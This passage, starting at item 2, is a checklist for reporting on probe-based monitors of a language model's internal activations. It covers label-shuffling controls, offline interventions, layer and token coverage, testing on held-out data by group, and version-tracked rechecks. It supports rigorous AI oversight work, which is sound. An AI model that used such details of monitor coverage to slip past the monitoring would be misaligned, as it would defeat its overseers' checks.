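2. Report the controls. Shuffle the labels within groups such as language, prompt length and data source. If the report claims that the model uses the property, add an offline intervention and random changes of the same size.
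3. State the coverage: which layers and token positions the monitor reads, what share of requests it records, and how the system chooses them.
4. Test the finished monitor, with its threshold fixed, on data from a source that played no part in training. Give the result for each group as well as the total.
5. Give the date of the last check and the versions of the model, the probe and the serving software. Repeat the check whenever one of them changes, and at regular intervals even if none does, because the traffic may have changed.
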